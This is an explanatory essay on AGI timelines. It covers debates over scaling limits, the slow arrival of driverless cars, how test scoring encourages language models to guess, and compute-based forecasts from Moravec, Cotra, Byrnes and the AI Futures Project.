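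Both Marcus and the advocates of scaling can claim to have been right about hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods. Marcus cited AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined a neural network with tree search. A language model that writes a program to multiply two long numbers also relies on explicit rules, but it learned from data how to write the program, as advocates of scaling expected. The K2-Horizon report still describes an established transformer with modifications rather than a system built around symbols.

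Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That claim hasn't been refuted, since developers added RL, tools and long reasoning to plain scaling, and people still disagree about whether the result is AGI. But the essay also suggested that limits might already have been reached. Marcus had already written in *Deep learning a critical appraisal* in 2018 that deep learning might be approaching a wall, which he said he had anticipated in 2012. His warnings were most accurate about reliability and least accurate about specific tasks that models couldn't yet do.

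### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest example of a technology whose obstacles lasted longer than forecasters predicted. These forecasters ran the companies and had access to their unpublished results.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | A ride-hailing car without a steering wheel by 2021 |
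| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 |

Google's project, now the company Waymo, opened fully driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, three years after Brin's date. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021. Ford closed its partner Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024. Tesla started a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. By February 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

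What held the industry back was the enormous variety of rare situations. Marcus's Nautilus essay describes a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road, so the driver had to take over. A car can drive well for months without meeting anything like that. Rare errors also make safety slow to demonstrate. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a driverless system is at least that safe, a company that has had no fatal crashes needs n miles such that

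(1 − 1/100,000,000)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 300 million. Waymo has driven more than 200 million. Injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates sooner.

Better neural networks, more driving data and faster computers all helped, but so did a narrower target. The early forecasts suggested a car that could replace a human driver. Waymo built a taxi service for areas it has mapped in detail, with remote staff who can advise a car that gets stuck. That is a real achievement, and it took a decade longer than producing a good demonstration. The delay is also a problem for the Believer's claim that a hard limit would have shown up early, because ordinary driving was the easy part and doing it well was little guide to how long the rest would take.

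### Language models that make things up

Factual errors have also lasted longer than many people expected. Pretraining rewards a model for plausible continuations, and a false date in a biography can be just as plausible as the true one. Later training and testing can make matters worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model does best by always guessing. If each wrong answer instead costs c points, guessing pays only when the model's chance p of being right satisfies

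p − (1 − p) × c > 0, so p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of three points, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

In September 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on a set of difficult factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% and declined to answer 1%. A small version of GPT-5 was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% and declined to answer 52%. The newer model gave about as many right answers but only about a third as many wrong ones, because it declined to answer much more often.

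Results from 2026 show the same pattern. *It's All Training* trained small models entirely on synthetic text derived from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Asked about people and things outside those articles, one model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web pages. The synthetic models also had the highest score for their size on a test of the factual accuracy of their writing. But they are far smaller than frontier models, and the better of the two still attempted an answer a third of the time when it should have had no relevant information. The K2-Horizon developers likewise used a separate round of RL to train their largest model to follow instructions and to abstain when necessary.

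Scale has reduced factual errors by giving models more knowledge, but it hasn't made them reliable at identifying the limits of that knowledge. The best remedies change what training rewards, but they also make models abstain more often, which leaves more questions for someone else to answer.

### What can be inferred from past success

The argument from past success draws on a biased sample. People remember vanishing gradients because somebody solved the problem and deep learning now dominates the field. They have largely forgotten the methods that never got past their obstacles. Nautilus lists several earlier fashions, including expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from human specialists. Writing and maintaining enough rules proved too laborious. Nobody solved that problem for expert systems, and the field moved to methods that learn from data. IBM's Watson,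 which the company once promoted as a revolution in medicine, was eventually sold off in parts.

A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how much the forgotten cases can matter. After s successes in n similar trials, it puts the chance of success in the next one at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who remembers five obstacles that were overcome and no failures would estimate a 6/7 (86%) chance of overcoming the next one. If they also counted five failures, the estimate would be 6/12 (50%). The chances of overcoming the next three in a row would be 67% and 15%, respectively. Obstacles in AI aren't similar trials, so these figures aren't forecasts for AGI, but they show that the conclusion depends heavily on which cases people count.

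A second problem is that many remedies created the next obstacle. The transformer made training parallel, but its record of earlier tokens now fills the memory of the chips that run it. Splitting models across chips made communication between chips a limit on large training runs. RL on checkable tasks kept progress going when gains from pretraining fell short of expectations, but it left developers with very little feedback per attempt. Each remedy was worth adopting, but a long list of solved problems isn't evidence that fewer remain.

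Patel ended his debate between the two positions by giving a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right. He noted that fusion power and flying cars had also looked possible in theory but had turned out to be intractably hard. His condition was that synthetic data or self-play had to work, and since then they have worked well for mathematics and code. That should raise his 70% somewhat, but not to near certainty, because it was harder to make them work for tasks that a program can't check.

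The record gives reason to distrust anyone who says that progress will stop because the present method has reached a limit. Researchers can change the method, and in 2024 the replacement was on sale before the reports of a slowdown appeared. The record gives much less support to the claim that present methods are already sufficient. Rectified linear units, attention and RL for reasoning were all changes in method, even when hardware made them practical.

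Earlier obstacles give little guidance on how long a remedy takes. Vanishing gradients held up deep networks for about 20 years, while OpenAI had an answer to the pretraining slowdown before most people had heard of the problem. The field now has far more researchers and money, which should shorten the wait. But the quick remedies used existing ideas, and we can't tell from past cases whether the next remedy will too.

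How quickly researchers overcome an obstacle seems to depend more on its kind than on its date. They have quickly solved problems they could reproduce in a laboratory and score within days, such as a network that wouldn't learn or a model that failed at mathematics. Rare errors in an open world have taken much longer to fix, both in self-driving cars and in language models. In both cases, people had working demonstrations many years before they could stop supervising the machine. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a highly autonomous system, so such errors count against a model even when it passes every test its developers can run.

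## How forecasters estimate the length of the gap

Earlier obstacles give little guidance on timing, so most people who try to forecast when AGI will arrive start from compute, which at least grows at a measurable rate. They estimate how much training compute AGI would need with today's algorithms, then work out when developers will have that much effective compute. Past trends help a good deal with the second step. Forecasters have no AGI to measure for the first step, so they have usually based that estimate on the human brain.

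### From the retina to a training run

Hans Moravec made a well-known early estimate in his 1998 essay *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* He began with the retina, because he could compare its work with that of a computer program. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, and the whole brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take

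10⁶ × 10 × 100 × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s, and he was about right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. But he also thought AI software tended to improve as fast as researchers' hardware, and no gaming PC can yet do a person's job.

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a more careful estimate. His main method counts signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and he allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. Multiplying these gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. After comparing this with other methods, he concluded that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

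These figures are for running a mind, but a developer first has to train one. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed for training in a report on "biological anchors" the same year. She was forecasting transformative AI, which Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*, defines as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Her highest was all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. (Alexander later gave this as 10⁴⁵.) In between, she estimated the computation needed to train a neural network that does as much computation per second as a brain. That depends on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did, which might be seconds or years.

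Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them. She then projected that chips would get cheaper, companies would spend more on training, and better algorithms would lower the requirement. Under these projections, the median date for meeting the requirement was in the early 2050s.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He mainly objected that the anchors measure a different process from the one that will produce AGI. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in tiny worms called nematodes. *Biological Anchors* paraphrases Yudkowsky as saying that worms eating other worms and scientists working in laboratories are such different ways of designing things that it makes no sense to estimate one from the other.

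Yudkowsky also expected progress to come from new methods that a smooth trend can't describe. For example, nobody could build a working aeroplane in 1900, however much money they had, but by 1920 many companies could. In a dialogue in the essay, he has Open Philanthropy reply that its model already includes better algorithms. Open Philanthropy's best guess was that these would halve the compute required every two to three years, and anyone who disagreed could enter another number. Alexander thought this adjustment covered ordinary progress but not a change of paradigm.

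Finally, Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's date was too late, because if known methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. This is persuasive if known methods would eventually reach AGI, because a better method can then only bring the date forward. But if known methods would never reach it, the date depends on when somebody finds one that does, which could be before or after the 2050s.

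### Which numbers were wrong

Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. By then, most forecasts of AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so Cotra's date looked about twenty years too late. He wanted to know why, since she had correctly predicted that AI would improve through huge increases in compute.

His answer relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox of a model that Tom Davidson had built on Cotra's. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* starts from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. Davidson guesses that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. His model also allows for AI speeding up research along the way, which brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the growth rates in both models with Epoch AI's measurements.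 Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of compute. They had ignored the trend towards longer training runs, but their bigger mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch's figure was 200%, or a threefold gain.

Altogether, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of about 2.5-fold. (Alexander gives the forecast as 3.6-fold, but that is Epoch's figure for the growth of compute alone.) A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance from the models of 2020 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, so

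at 2.5-fold growth: 12 ÷ log₁₀(2.5) ≈ 30 years, or 2050

at 10.7-fold growth: 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years, or 2032

When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this parameter than on any other. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. She assumed slower progress than they found, because researchers could optimise directly for an image test but had no such test for transformative AI. Alexander thinks she adjusted in the wrong direction, because matching AlexNet was an easy target.

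Her model's forecast was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as the median forecast of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that this was partly because the model used single values for important quantities, such as algorithmic progress, when it should have used ranges.

The review supports Cotra less than Alexander suggests, because Crox could check only the growth rates. Nobody has tested the estimate of twelve orders of magnitude, and Alexander's evidence for it is mostly that it fits how far AI seems to have come and how far it seems to have left to go. An error in that estimate now matters less than it used to, because if the true requirement is 10,000 times higher, that adds ten years at the old growth rate but only about four at the new one, as long as the faster growth continues.

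One part of the estimate supports Yudkowsky's complaint. Cotra judged that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. *Open Thread 422* relays an observation by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that she based this largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He notes that the same comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contained little information about the algorithms.

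Yudkowsky was also closer on the date. Alexander doesn't attribute this to a new paradigm, because he considers reasoning models too small a change to count as one. But those models improved a great deal without much growth in training compute, and Cotra's model had no term for that kind of improvement.

### Byrnes and the gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, mentioned earlier for his doubts about continual learning, reaches a very different conclusion from the same brain estimates. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AGI at human speed. By human-level he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, which is far more than AGI requires. He also assumes researchers have known how to build such a system for about three years and have had time to make it efficient.

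Byrnes begins with Carlsmith's figures and argues for the low end. He thinks that 10¹⁴ synapses is much better supported than 10¹⁵, and that one FLOP per signal is probably enough. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about what the card can do. He suspects the real requirement is far lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a chip without simulating neurons. For comparison, a programmer who tried to reproduce a 1990 Super Nintendo console perfectly needed a PC about 1,000 times as fast, but less faithful programs played the same games on ordinary PCs in the 1990s.

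Memory is a weaker part of his case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information. In 2024 he raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people who had memorised thousands of books. He did not change his probabilities, although the card holds only 24 gigabytes.

Byrnes says less about training, but he compares it with raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer, which takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, twenty years comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If developers could train AGI with that little compute, they have had enough chips for years and lack only the method. Byrnes is quite confident that AGI at von Neumann's level needs important new ideas, though he is less sure about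 weaker systems.

The calculation leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. Byrnes thinks a small team could reproduce that part by trial and error. But Amodei suggests that pretraining partly serves the same purpose as evolution, and if he is right, twenty years of brain activity is a large underestimate. Byrnes says his conclusion is most likely to be wrong if researchers miss one important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with much more computation, in which case AGI would need huge data centres.

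### An illustration with a missing idea

A simple example shows how much a missing idea can change a forecast. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose the best models have 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute behind them. Then

years to wait = ln(compute needed ÷ 5 × 10²⁶) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If AGI needs 10³⁰ FLOP with today's algorithms, developers have to multiply effective compute by 2,000. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and developers get there in 2.8 years. If training compute only doubles each year, effective compute grows sixfold and they need 4.2 years. If AGI needs 10³⁴ FLOP, it takes 6.2 years at the faster rate and 9.4 years at the slower one.

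Now suppose AGI also needs an idea that nobody has had, and researchers have a 10% chance of finding it each year. The chance that they have found it within t years is 1 − 0.9^t, which passes 50% after about 6.6 years. AGI can't arrive until developers have both the idea and the compute, and then they still have to build it:

date of AGI = the later of (date of the idea, date of sufficient compute) + time to build

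The last column of the table allows one year for building.

| Compute needed | Yearly growth | Years until compute is sufficient | Chance that the idea has arrived by then | Median years to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 15-fold | 2.8 | 26% | 7.6 |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 6-fold | 4.2 | 36% | 7.6 |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 15-fold | 6.2 | 48% | 7.6 |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 6-fold | 9.4 | 63% | 10.4 |

The median is the same in the first three rows, although one compute requirement is 10,000 times the other. Refining the compute estimate affects the median only when the requirement is high and growth is slow. There is also a 10% chance that researchers take more than 22 years to find the idea.

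Someone who isn't sure that an idea is missing should combine the two cases. If they give even odds that present methods are enough, and assume a need for 10³⁰ FLOP and 15-fold growth, the median wait falls to 3.8 years, including the year of building. But there is still a 10% chance of waiting more than 16 years, which the median alone doesn't show.

The example also treats the two dates as independent, even though the idea partly determines how much compute AGI needs. If the idea cut the requirement from 10³⁴ to 10³⁰ FLOP, it would bring the compute date forward by 3.4 years at the faster growth rate. If Byrnes is right, the idea could make the compute date irrelevant.

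More compute also helps people find ideas, because they can run more and larger experiments and use better models to do some of the research. If the yearly chance of discovery rises from 10% to 30% after three years, the median wait for the idea falls from 6.6 years to about four. If investors lost interest, however, laboratories would buy fewer chips and hire fewer researchers, and both dates would move back.

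### What current forecasts assume

The detailed forecasts with the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasters used to rely on METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that this method had huge weaknesses. They couldn't say what horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. By August they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

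The forecasters' dates have moved both earlier and later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later revised the figure to 75%. That spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for replacing programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

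On 5 November, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's own median for the first milestone had been about 2030.

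The forecasters use several methods, and nearly all give dates in 2027. One extrapolates "research taste", or skill at choosing promising research, and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, and gives late 2027. Staff members' reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. The forecasters' full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

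This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from one company, and METR's study was the biggest reason for the change. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of such fast progress by November. That could mean AI is further along than the group thought, or that the model is unreliable. The group also has to assume that AI's skill at AI research will keep improving on trend until it surpasses the best human researchers. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI and Google are evidence against extrapolating such trends.

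Other people who follow the field closely are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though without a slowdown he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, now at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year." The article also notes that many premises behind such forecasts remain hotly contested.

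Two broader surveys give later dates, but both predate METR's study and cover different things. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two questions about AGI, each with its own list of tests. The easier list includes a conversation test and an old video game, while the harder one includes a two-hour conversation with expert judges and assembling a complicated model car.

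| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Must pass the easier tests | August 2028 |
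| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Must pass the harder tests, including assembly | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | Same | 2050 |

Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, so if half of that falls before 2050, the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40%. That agreement could come years after AGI does.

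None of these forecasts is directly about AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The expert panel's milestone is more demanding, because a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. The harder Metaculus question requires a robot. A Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive well before AGI if AI research is easier to automate than other work, although its developers would presumably use it to look for what was still missing.

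The forecasters also differ in how they treat the missing idea. Lifland and colleagues mostly extrapolate trends, which leaves no room for a long wait unless progress stalls. The panel's members didn't have to use any model. If one missing idea were the only obstacle, their median of 2050 would mean that researchers had less than a 3% chance of finding it each year. The panel may have had other delays in mind, such as regulation, a shortage of chips or the time needed to automate the last few occupations. Otherwise, its median expert expects a far slower search than the one in the earlier example, which assumed a 10% chance each year.
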